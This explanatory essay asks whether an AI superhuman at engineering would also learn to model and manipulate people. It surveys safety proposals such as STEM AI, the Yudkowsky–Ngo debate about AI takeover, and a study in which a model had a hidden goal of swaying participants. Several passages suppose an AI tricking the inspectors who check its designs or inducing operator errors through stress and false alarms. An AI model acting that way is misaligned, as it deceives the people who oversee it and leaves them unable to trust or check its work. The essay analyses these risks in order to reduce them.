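# Must an AI that is superhuman at engineering also learn to understand and manipulate people?

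## What does the question ask?

AI systems can now design working computer processors and hold conversations that change people's minds. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI might cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how closely these two abilities are linked. They ask whether a future AI that designs machines, materials or software better than any human engineer would also have to understand people well enough to manipulate them.

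People would still have to check a superhuman AI engineer's work. Its designs might be too complicated for any inspector to follow in full, so inspectors would rely partly on the system's own explanation of why a design is sound. A system that knew nothing about people could hardly set out to trick them with that explanation. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a good psychological model of humans would make it much easier for an AI to hack into secure systems, hide its activity or manipulate its overseers, because the AI could infer what mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook. If an AI can become superhuman at engineering without that knowledge, developers can choose whether to include it, and some safety researchers have proposed leaving it out. If it can't, anyone who builds such an AI also gives it some of what it would need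 to manipulate people.

### Superhuman engineering

ABET, an organisation that accredits engineering degrees, defines engineering design in its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025* as working out a process, a single part or a whole system "to meet desired needs and specifications within constraints". A slightly narrower definition suits the question better: engineering design is choosing a structure, material, circuit, molecule or program that meets stated requirements within stated limits. This leaves out the work engineers do to find out what a client needs before anyone has written it down. This work obviously takes some understanding of people, so counting it as design would settle the question before anyone had looked at the evidence.

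Many researchers define "superhuman" using a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, which ranks a system by the share of people it outperforms at a task. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the thresholds as more than 50 per cent for "competent", 90 for "expert" and 99 for "virtuoso". A superhuman system outperforms everybody. The scale treats breadth separately, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rates as superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists other superhuman systems, including Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's 3D shape more accurately than the best scientists can.

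Engineering is much wider than any of these tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general AI for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several domains. A superhuman engineer would roughly fit this category. It would not have to be a superintelligence, a term *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves for an AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains that interest people. Persuasion is one of those tasks, so a superintelligence would be superhuman at it by definition. The question is therefore open only for a system that is superhuman at engineering and whose other abilities are unspecified.

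### How AI systems learn

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights in response to examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. The developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network, which gradually picks up the patterns in them. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans.

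In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from a program that checks a proof or runs code. People's preferences carry much more information about human beings than the program's results do. Results feedback covers only the finished output, while process feedback also covers how the system reached it.

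An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do.

### Human models

Kumar and Garrabrant used "human models" mainly to mean what an AI learns about human values and preferences. Their example is a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A slightly broader definition is useful, in which a human model is any internal representation a system can use to predict what people believe, want, approve of or do.

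On that definition, human modelling comes in degrees. A program that sizes staircases may contain nothing about people except a range of comfortable step heights. One that plans bus routes has to predict how many passengers will travel where and when, but it can treat them as a flow, like water in pipes. A system with access to one inspector's past reports might predict which calculations that inspector never checks. Theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends, begins somewhere between the last two examples.

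It is hard to keep an AI from learning anything at all about people because, as Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out, even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a proposal for an AI that is extremely good with technology and deliberately poor at modelling minds, therefore lets the AI use an approved class of models of people, but nothing more detailed. That class could include a somewhat finer model of what the programmers intend, as long as it was not good enough for the AI to manipulate them psychologically. A yes-or-no definition of human modelling would hide most of the difficulty, which is deciding how detailed the approved models can be.

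### What manipulation takes

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair means or foul. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them, pressing them or exploiting their weaknesses, so that the influence bypasses their own judgement. Arguments about AI often treat "understanding people" and "manipulating people" as one ability, when at least four things are involved:

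- facts about people, for example that most of them hate losing money more than they enjoy gaining it;
- the ability to predict what a particular person will think or do;
- skill at influencing people;
- the disposition to use that skill without their consent.

It is possible to know facts about people without being able to predict their behavior, to predict it without being able to change it, and to be able to manipulate people without doing so. Someone could memorize thousands of facts from a psychology textbook and still be unable to predict what a particular person will do. Parents may know exactly how their teenager will answer a request but have no idea how to get a different answer. A good doctor doesn't frighten patients into accepting treatment, even though he could do so for almost any treatment.

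AI systems show some of the same separation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, and the model had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

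In the public-policy conversations the researchers used a second AI model to count eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one turned up in 30.3 per cent of responses from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed or hardened their views, or in how many agreed to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. The picture was less clean elsewhere. Manipulative instructions hardened more people's views about the investment, and turned more people around on the supplement. So the rate at which a model tries to manipulate is a poor guide to how much influence it has, which is a reason to keep disposition and skill apart. (The experiment measured influence of every kind, fair argument included, and the stakes were a few dollars or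 less.)

Predicting people and influencing them may also be separate abilities. Akbulut and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring messages to the individual had only small effects, while including many factual claims had much larger ones. They also cite a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, so the question is not settled.

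A system's disposition to manipulate may depend partly on its circumstances. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) traces manipulation partly to incentives. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward often depends on what they do. A system whose outputs hardly affect anyone probably has no such incentive, however much it knows.

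### Readings of "must"

People who say that a superhuman engineer "must" understand people can mean different things. The strictest claim is that a system logically cannot be superhuman at engineering without a substantial model of people. One working counterexample would refute this claim, even if it were too expensive for anyone to build another.

A weaker claim is that a particular training method, such as pretraining on human text followed by reinforcement learning, will probably produce a human model along with the engineering skill, whether or not the developer wants one. The answer can then depend on the training method. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI that learned in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one that learned from human text and video.

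On the remaining reading, the question is whether competition would stop developers from building a great engineer that knows nothing of people, even if they could. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) splits this pressure into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a given training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A method can have either one without the other. A reader of Arbital's page was thinking of performance competitiveness when they commented that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety.

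People who give opposite answers to this question may both be right, because "must" can be read in different ways. Chess illustrates this without prejudging the answer for engineering. A superhuman chess program doesn't logically need to understand people, since AlphaZero reached that level by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. But if a developer starts with a language model and trains it further on chess, the program will probably understand people, because the model will have read a great deal about them before it plays a single game. And a company that sells chess lessons will want a program that can predict a beginner's mistakes, even if superhuman play doesn't logically require that ability.

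### Four system designs

The question also depends on what kind of system is meant. A *formal solver* is a system built for one precisely stated technical problem. AlphaFold is close to a real example, though it predicts the shapes of proteins rather than designing proteins. Its inputs are amino acid sequences, and its task doesn't require a theory of mind. The boundary of the category is not entirely clear. Bengio and colleagues count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt models of its kind to many tasks.

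A *people-free scientist* would be an AI that is competent across science and engineering but has learned from no material about people. The best-known version is Hubinger's "STEM AI", a proposal to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which show what happens inside a network, to make sure that it was not modelling anything outside those problems. Hubinger expected such a system to be far less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour. He suggested that it might work on protein folding or nanotechnology.

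A *general model*, by contrast, is a language model that first learns from human text and then works on engineering. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the improvement of a simple processor, while another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, made the changes and analysed them. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. All of these models had learned from large amounts of human writing before they worked on this processor.

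A *technical agent* is a general model that pursues a technical goal over many steps and can reach people or the internet while it does so. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system that comes close. The agent received a 219-word requirements document and worked for 12 hours without human help. It drew up a design, reviewed it, wrote tests, traced faults, revised the circuit to make it faster, and produced a complete processor layout in the file format that chip factories use. The processor performs roughly like an Intel Celeron from 2011. The agent generally needs only three tools, which are a command line, a file editor and the ability to start copies of itself for subtasks. The paper mentions no contact between the agent and anyone outside the project during the run. Adding a web browser and an email account would make the same system a technical agent in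 the full sense without changing what it knows about people.

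## How much does an engineering task reveal about people?

How much an engineer needs to understand people depends on what they are designing. The designer of a cockpit has to consider how people think, which the designer of a processor can largely ignore. Six tasks, from a wing section to a consumer app, show how this requirement grows.

### From a wing to an app

A wing section is the outline you would see if you sliced through a wing. Its designer trades lift against drag, weight and stiffness, and treats passengers as a load in kilograms. The safety margin reflects how much risk regulators are willing to accept, but the designer receives it as a number and doesn't have to know why regulators chose it.

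A protein binder is a protein that sticks to a particular target molecule, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. Its designer has to know the target's shape and chemistry and, if the binder is a medicine, how the human immune system might react to it. Knowing about the immune system is knowing something about people, but only about their bodies. People's beliefs and wishes don't affect how tightly two proteins stick together.

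A chip layout designer places components and wires so that signals arrive on time and the chip doesn't overheat. The programs people run affect this work because they determine which parts of the chip are used most heavily. Designers can test the layout on a set of typical programs without asking why people run them.

A city transit network is different because its success depends on what people do. *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes* (Poudel and Li, 2025) describes a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to design bus routes for Bloomington, Indiana. It worked from a map of 143 locations and 243 road links, and from census-based estimates of the total number of trips between each pair of places. The system built 16 routes one location at a time, and a traffic simulation scored the result. When Poudel and Li assumed that every traveller would take the bus, the share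 of potential riders who boarded was 25.6 per cent higher than on the city's real network, and the average wait was 30.9 per cent shorter.

Poudel and Li's system needed very little information about people, only the trip totals, a fixed share of travellers who use the bus, and the length of their journeys. Holliday (2025), in *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design*, redesigned the bus network of Laval, Quebec, on the assumption that passengers take the quickest route and that each change of bus counts as five extra minutes. The five minutes reflect people's dislike of changing buses, but the program needs only the number. Official British guidance, the Department for Transport's *Public Transport Assignment*, also covers fares, waiting time and different classes of user. None of this required a theory of mind. But Poudel and Li set the share of travellers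 who take the bus by hand, at 100 per cent in one scenario and 30 per cent in another. A planner who wanted to predict that share would have to know much more about what residents like and can afford.

A cockpit designer has to know what pilots can see and reach, how fast they respond to an alarm, and which mistakes they make when they are tired. On many airliners the landing-gear lever ends in a small wheel and the flap lever in something shaped like a flap, so that pilots can tell them apart by touch. The designer also has to anticipate what pilots will believe. If the autopilot has changed mode and the pilot thinks it hasn't, the pilot may do the wrong thing even though the controls are well designed. Foreseeing that false belief and designing a display that corrects it takes at least a simple theory of mind.

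A consumer app is often designed to get people to behave in a particular way. The company wants them to sign up, come back every day and perhaps pay, so the designer has to predict what they want and what would change their habits. This is close to persuasion, and a designer who deliberately makes a subscription confusing to cancel is manipulating users.

An AI could therefore outperform every human engineer at designing wings, proteins and chips with almost no model of people, and still count as a broad engineer. It could probably design very good bus networks too, if someone else estimated the demand. An AI that was superhuman at all six tasks would have to understand people fairly well.

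### How engineers model people

Engineers have their own models of people, and some of these look more like physics than psychology. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treated each person in a crowd as if forces were pushing them around. The first force pulls a pedestrian back to the speed and direction they would prefer:

acceleration = (preferred velocity − actual velocity) ÷ relaxation time

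The relaxation time governs how quickly people return to their preferred speed, and Helbing and Molnár set it at half a second. Preferred speeds in their simulations averaged 1.34 metres per second. If the crowd slows someone with that preferred speed to 0.84 metres per second, the equation gives an acceleration of (1.34 − 0.84) ÷ 0.5, or 1 metre per second squared.

Walls and other pedestrians repel the walker, and the repulsion weakens exponentially with distance. Anything outside a 200-degree field of view has half the usual influence. The full model also includes attraction to friends, street artists and window displays, which fades as the walker loses interest, but Helbing and Molnár left this attraction out of their simulations.

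These few rules reproduce some familiar crowd behaviour. On a walkway ten metres wide, simulated pedestrians going in opposite directions formed about four lanes. At a narrow door, once one person got through, others followed until pressure from the opposing group reversed the flow. No simulated pedestrian had a strategy or knew the others' intentions. Helbing and Molnár assumed that people walk more or less automatically, and they thought predicting where someone decides to go would take a different kind of model.

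Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make mistakes at work, so that they can include human error in a safety calculation alongside broken pumps and stuck valves. One method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005. An analyst multiplies a base error rate by factors for eight conditions, such as available time, stress, complexity and training. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives a base rate of 1 in 1,000 for a simple action, such as pressing a button. The 2005 manual gives a base rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking from interpreting the instruments to deciding what to do.

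Suppose that several systems fail at once in a control room and unexpected alarms go off. An operator has to work out which valve to close, and then close it. The manual doubles the error rate for high stress and multiplies it by five for a highly complex task. If stress affects both steps but only the diagnosis is complex, the calculation is:

- diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1
- action: 0.001 × 2 × 1 = 0.002
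- total: 0.1 + 0.002 = 0.102

The operator would fail about one time in ten, compared with about one time in 90 under normal conditions. Almost all of the risk comes from the diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same difficulty twice, so the calculation is right only if stress and complexity each cause errors separately. (The commission's staff have since developed a newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.)

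SPAR-H, a method of human reliability analysis, in effect lists conditions in which people fail. A manipulator who wants an operator to fail could try to create those conditions, for instance by inventing a deadline or triggering false alarms. An AI that knew only human reliability analysis would already know that pressure causes mistakes.

It would know very little about any particular operator, though. SPAR-H analysts estimate how long an average operator needs. Whaley and colleagues point out that analysts can't predict who will face the situation, and that everyone handles stress a little differently. A table of error rates doesn't include what the operator believes about the reactor, whom she trusts or which argument would persuade her to ignore an alarm, and Helbing and Molnár's pedestrian model doesn't include beliefs at all.

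According to *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026), a fuller model of a person has to track what the person has observed, what they believe as a result, what they intend, what they then do, and often what they think other people believe. The crowd model leaves out beliefs and intentions and predicts movement directly from the situation, which is enough to design a railway station. To get a particular inspector to approve a bad design, an AI would probably need to model the inspector's beliefs and intentions as well, or have a lot of practice on inspectors.

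### What tasks and rooms give away

Engineers choose what goes into a crowd model, but an AI might also pick up information about people that nobody meant to give it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant discuss the example of an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from an invented city, then on more outlandish data, and they get reasonable-looking designs with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant thought it would be difficult even to specify this task without modelling people at all, because the network is for people to use. They expected abstract puzzles to leak less information about people, but to leak more if someone had tuned them to encode problems that matter to humans.

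The Bloomington data give some idea of how much an engineering task reveals about people. The most popular destination attracts 1,681 vehicle trips an hour, while the busiest starting point sends out only 344. A system could learn from these figures that trips start all over the city and converge on a few places. It couldn't learn what the travellers do when they get there or how they feel about their jobs.

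A place where people have lived for a while can reveal more, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers what people want from how they have left their surroundings. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase that is in the way. Because the vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room, the robot can infer that she cares about it.

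A calculation with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that someone who didn't care about vases would have a 30 per cent chance of breaking this one on each crossing. The chance of the vase surviving all ten crossings would then be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If Alice avoids vases, the chance is close to 100 per cent, so an intact vase is about 35 times as likely if she cares. Shah and colleagues' algorithm does a more elaborate version of this calculation. It considers the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived, and searches for the preferences θ that maximise p(s₀ | θ), the probability of the room being in its present state s₀. The robot can learn much less about carpets this way, because a carpet looks the same whether or not Alice minds people walking on it.

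In simple simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase without being told to. In another test it had no instructions, but there were two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and it worked out that it should pick apples. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep going and delivered the remaining battery.

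The robot also made mistakes. The evidence from the train was almost as consistent with Alice disliking batteries as with her liking a running train, so the robot inferred both. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot a lot of help. They told it how its world worked and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and they called these assumptions unrealistic. They also built in the assumption that Alice usually, though not always, acts to get what she wants. Without some such assumption, an intact vase isn't evidence about anybody. A more capable AI might reach the assumption by itself, but even then it could infer from the room only that Alice wants her vase intact. It would still have to find out what could persuade her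 to break it.

### Can people write the whole specification?

People could try to avoid the problem by doing all the human modelling themselves, turning each useful task into a precise technical problem that the machine only has to solve. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that an AI without human models would depend on something like this. This is already close to normal practice for wings, since an engineer can write down the required lift, the maximum weight and the loads the wing has to survive.

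The bus network is harder. When a route is finished, Poudel and Li's scoring formula gives up to 30 points for the share of the city's travel demand that the network connects, and subtracts points in proportion to the average journey time, up to 15 points at one hour. If one neighbourhood accounts for 1 per cent of all trips, leaving it out loses 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 points. Shortening the average journey by 72 seconds gains the same amount, 15 × 72 ÷ 3,600. So if leaving the neighbourhood out saves more than 72 seconds and the formula's other terms stay the same, the best-scoring network gives it no bus, even if hardly anyone there owns a car.

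The city could add a rule that every neighbourhood must have a stop, but it might then need another for night workers and another for people who can't walk far. Shah and colleagues point out that a designer has to specify both what a machine should do and the much larger range of things it shouldn't do. People easily forget the prohibitions because the world already satisfies them, as when Alice doesn't mention the vase because nobody has broken it.

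Kumar and Garrabrant made a similar objection to their own proposal. They noted that explicit specifications usually omit things people care about, and found it hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling humans. A machine that has to guess what someone meant needs some model of that person. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) cites earlier research in which agents without that kind of context took instructions literally and failed when the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous.

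*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model of the user helps coding agents. The agents worked on 500 real software problems, with vague requests in place of the full descriptions, and could ask a simulated user questions. In one condition, a second agent inferred the user's goals and preferences and advised the first. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the advice raised the success rate from 51.9 to 63.4 per cent. In a harder version, simulated users had different habits based on real developers, and some disliked answering questions, but the agents could look at records of earlier sessions. In that version, the rate rose from 18.1 to 59.7 per cent with the advice. Seventeen professional developers also used the system in their own work for three weeks and accepted 86 per cent of its suggestions at least in part.

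These results support the objection but don't refute the proposal. The coding agent was a language model even without its adviser, so the experiment never tested an agent that didn't model people at all. The agent also succeeded by passing tests from the original, fully described problems. Much of the missing information was therefore already in writing, and a user could have avoided much of the guessing by supplying the full description.

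Much of the advice was mundane, such as "keep your code edit minimal". However, the adviser also recorded users' emotional states and built a profile of each person over many sessions. Such a profile would be far more useful to a manipulator than a SPAR-H table, which doesn't describe any particular person. An AI can design cockpits using knowledge of typical pilots, but one that has to interpret vague requests learns about the individual people it works for. Those people may also be the ones who check its designs.

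Zhou and colleagues gave the two jobs to separate agents, but both were general language models, so each still knew about both people and engineering. Developers might go further by having one AI that understands people write the specification and another that knows only engineering carry it out. The engineering AI could then remain ignorant of people, but developers would still have to worry about the AI that wrote the specification.

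The AI could also ask a person whenever the specification didn't settle something. It might report that two bus networks have the same score but serve different streets, and let the city choose. If the networks differ in only a few ways, the AI can list every difference without a model of people. But they can differ in thousands of ways, and an AI that doesn't know what people care about can't tell which differences are worth mentioning.

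Krishna and colleagues' agent designed a whole processor from a 219-word specification, but it was a general model that had presumably read a great deal about what engineers expect from a processor, so it could fill in whatever the document left out. Its success is therefore weak evidence that short specifications are enough. A people-free scientist could learn many of the same conventions from technical manuals. It would have more trouble with a 219-word request for a bus network, because the missing details would concern the residents. A longer document could supply those details, but it would have to describe when people work, who can't climb steps and which streets they avoid at night, so the AI would learn about people from the specification itself.

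## Do technical and social skill rest on the same abilities?

If manipulating people draws on the same abilities as engineering, an AI might be close to being able to do it even if it had learned very little about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for something like this in September 2021, in a typed conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They mainly discussed whether an AI that could do advanced science could also take over the world. Manipulating people was one part of that question, alongside making plans and pursuing goals, so much of what they said bears only indirectly on social skill.

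### The argument from shared abilities

Yudkowsky never set the argument out formally, and he asked readers not to present anything in the conversation as his main argument about AI. It can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution favoured humans who could make stone tools and deal with other humans. It never favoured anyone for proving theorems or designing cars.
2. Humans can prove theorems and design cars all the same, so they must be reusing reasoning abilities that evolved for other purposes.
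3. Training an AI on hard enough technical problems will probably produce similar general abilities, because these are what solve the problems.
4. The same abilities also work for predicting and influencing people.
5. An AI that is superhuman at engineering will therefore be close to being able to manipulate people, even if nobody trained it to.

The claim that humans reuse their abilities rests partly on anatomy. Humans have a visual cortex for seeing and a cerebellar cortex that helps control movement but, as Yudkowsky put it, no "Car Design Cortex". He had made the same point years earlier to the economist Robin Hanson, who, by Yudkowsky's account, expected that developers would have to train AI on many separate domains. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 later generalised more widely, and with a simpler architecture, than even Yudkowsky had argued for.

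Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares humans with the peregrine falcon, which can dive at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which can dive miles below the surface. Humans have built machines that fly faster and dive deeper, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

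Yudkowsky used an analogy about cars to explain why training an AI in one skill also gives it others. Suppose a developer trains an AI to drive only red cars. What the AI learns about steering, braking and traffic works equally well in a blue car, so it will be able to drive blue cars too, without having been trained on them. The developer might get the AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but couldn't make it excellent at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones.

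*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sets out a view that applies the analogy directly to engineering. On this view, nobody can remove an advanced AI's ability to deceive and plot but keep its ability to engineer nanotechnology, because the two are one capability. Yudkowsky made a more careful claim, about what training will probably produce. He told Ngo that his understanding of intelligence ruled out very little in principle, and that he was concerned with what developers would build first using methods like today's.

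He also admitted that he found it very hard to explain what the shared abilities are. His best attempt described them as a kind of search, in which a mind considers possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results and picks an action that scores well. An engineer might search this way for the lightest beam that will hold ten tonnes, and a con artist for a story that will persuade someone to sign.

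### What Yudkowsky conceded

The link is weakest in mathematics, where Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might advance a long way before its abilities spread to anything else. He thought a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising a huge number of fairly shallow patterns through self-play and then searching very deeply, without needing to understand mathematics as abstractly as humans do. In written comments he exchanged with Ngo later that month, he was "pretty fine" with the idea that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before any AI could end the world. Ngo also expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while it was still far from general, so they disagreed less about mathematics than about science and engineering.

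Science is harder to separate from other abilities. Ngo guessed Yudkowsky would say that humans have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often design experiments. Designing an experiment means planning an action whose result depends on which hypothesis is true, which is already quite close to planning in general. He thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, might be less dangerous than an active scientist but more dangerous than a pure mathematician.

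Yudkowsky called the design of nanosystems, or molecule-sized machines, a "lethally dangerous" thing to ask of a superintelligence. But he considered it less dangerous than having the AI write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. If humanity survived, he hoped it would be by using a superintelligence only for that kind of engineering. He expected any workable safety plan to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that its task didn't require.

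This is a bigger concession than it looks, because nobody would say that driving red cars is safer for an AI than driving blue ones. If designing nanosystems is safer than modelling psychology in detail, an AI can do the first without doing much of the second. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would still have the ability and not be using it. That reply works for cars because a driver needs nothing more to switch from red to blue, but an AI would have to acquire a detailed model of human psychology before it could use one.

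### Ngo's replies

Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what theorem-proving involves will underestimate how much it has in common with toolmaking and manipulation. Ngo replied that people can also make the opposite mistake, since those who don't know how various human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any intelligent being can both see and hear. Not knowing how reasoning works is therefore a poor reason to expect technical and social skill to be either linked or separate.

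Ngo also argued that training decides which traits an AI develops. He imagined an AI that had learned to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory. Similarly, an AI that only answered questions would lack many of the traits people need to achieve things in the world.

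Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, an early language model. As he remembered it, the model had trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or short chunks of text, and then coped with passages of about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. The example shows that an AI can go beyond the limits of its training, but a longer passage is still text, so the change is much more like a superficial variation on a familiar task than a move from engineering to understanding people.

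Ngo expected an AI to lack self-awareness and the long-term pursuit of goals, rather than knowledge of people. In his later exchange with Yudkowsky, he listed internet text, books and videos among the likely sources of training data for advanced AI. If training rewards an AI for predicting what people write, by Ngo's own reasoning it will learn a good deal about people. His argument therefore supports the idea of an AI scientist that knows little about people, but gives little reason to expect the same of a general model.

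Ngo also pointed out that evolution did very little to prepare human brains for science. He inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world, or at other things humans evolved to do. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far developers could improve an AI's scientific ability before it gained the other abilities too.

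Ngo imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as real chimpanzees are to physical survival, and claimed that it would be superhuman at scientific research. He also claimed that an AI trained only to answer questions, even at human level, would have trouble with practical tasks in the world. He thought teaching it those tasks would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching an adult human a new subject. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted this. She thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than science has with life in a chimpanzee troop.

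Barnes's objection is good when the AI predicts people, since anyone who can predict how an inspector will react to each of five explanations can choose the best one, but it is much weaker when the AI predicts only materials or circuits. The species Ngo describes is a useful reminder that humans find conversation easy and calculus hard because of their particular history, and that an AI with a different history could find the reverse. Ngo himself called the species a "pretty weird thought experiment" that might not add much.

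### How much can the human case show?

One reader of the published conversation questioned whether humans could have come to prove theorems without reusing older abilities. No ancestor of ours survived by proving theorems, so no brain region could have evolved for it. Any species that came to prove theorems would have to use abilities it already had for something else. We would therefore see this reuse in humans even if there were quite separate ways to prove theorems, so we can't use it to judge whether those ways exist.

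The same reader suggested that evolution might be a common cause of both skills, because it gave humans a general-purpose way of reasoning that they apply to theorems and to each other. Humans are then an example of one possible kind of mind that has both skills. That is some evidence for Yudkowsky, but perhaps not much once we know how humans came to be that way, since a mind produced differently could have one skill without the other. This objection fails if AI training also tends to produce general-purpose reasoning. Yudkowsky therefore needs evidence about AI training, which the human brain can't provide.

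AI training may differ in this respect. Ngo pointed out that human genes pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to relearn what its parents knew. He argued that without this restriction, individual humans would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks, and Yudkowsky agreed. An AI isn't under the same pressure because its weights keep what it learned in training, and developers can copy them. It could therefore get further than a human on stored patterns before it needed general reasoning.

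Humans may also have some mental abilities that evolved specifically for dealing with each other. *General intelligence* mentions that humans evolved "special support" for running, throwing stones and outwitting other minds, and suggests that a weaker but still very general intelligence might lack some of it. If so, general reasoning explains only part of human social skill, and an AI with the same reasoning ability wouldn't automatically have the rest. It might still learn to do what those abilities do in another way, as computers have with chess.

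Nobody has defined the shared abilities precisely, either. In a public exchange reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky's published conversation, Ngo complained to Yudkowsky that the idea wasn't defined well enough to make reliable predictions, and asked for a striking prediction that had come true. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was holding the idea to the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity predicted Neptune, but no one expects a discovery like that from probability theory, which is a tool for reasoning about many subjects.

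That is a fair defence of a mathematical tool. However, the claim that training an AI in engineering brings it close to manipulating people is about the world. If it is true, AI systems should at least gain social skill as their technical skill grows, even when their training data contain no more about people than before.

Rohin Shah, who also led the work on the robot and the vase, expected an AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to real planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break between rules of thumb and planning. If Shah is right, developers who regularly test an engineering AI should see any social skill growing and have time to respond, whereas a sharp break would give them far less warning.

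### Why general engineers may come first

Even if a narrow superhuman engineer is possible, developers may never build one. Rob Bensinger argued this in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), using the term "STEM-level AGI" for an AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as humans do. The term describes a level of ability, and he expected systems that reached it to be good at other things too. Hubinger's similarly named "STEM AI" is a proposal to restrict what an AI learns.

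Bensinger gave two examples of work that he expected only a general reasoner to automate: open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, and all the scientific work that people do in some hard science. He suspected that a narrow system could in principle do either job without being able to reason about the other sciences. But he very strongly expected people to find ways to build general reasoners first, for the same basic reason that evolution came upon general intelligence so early.

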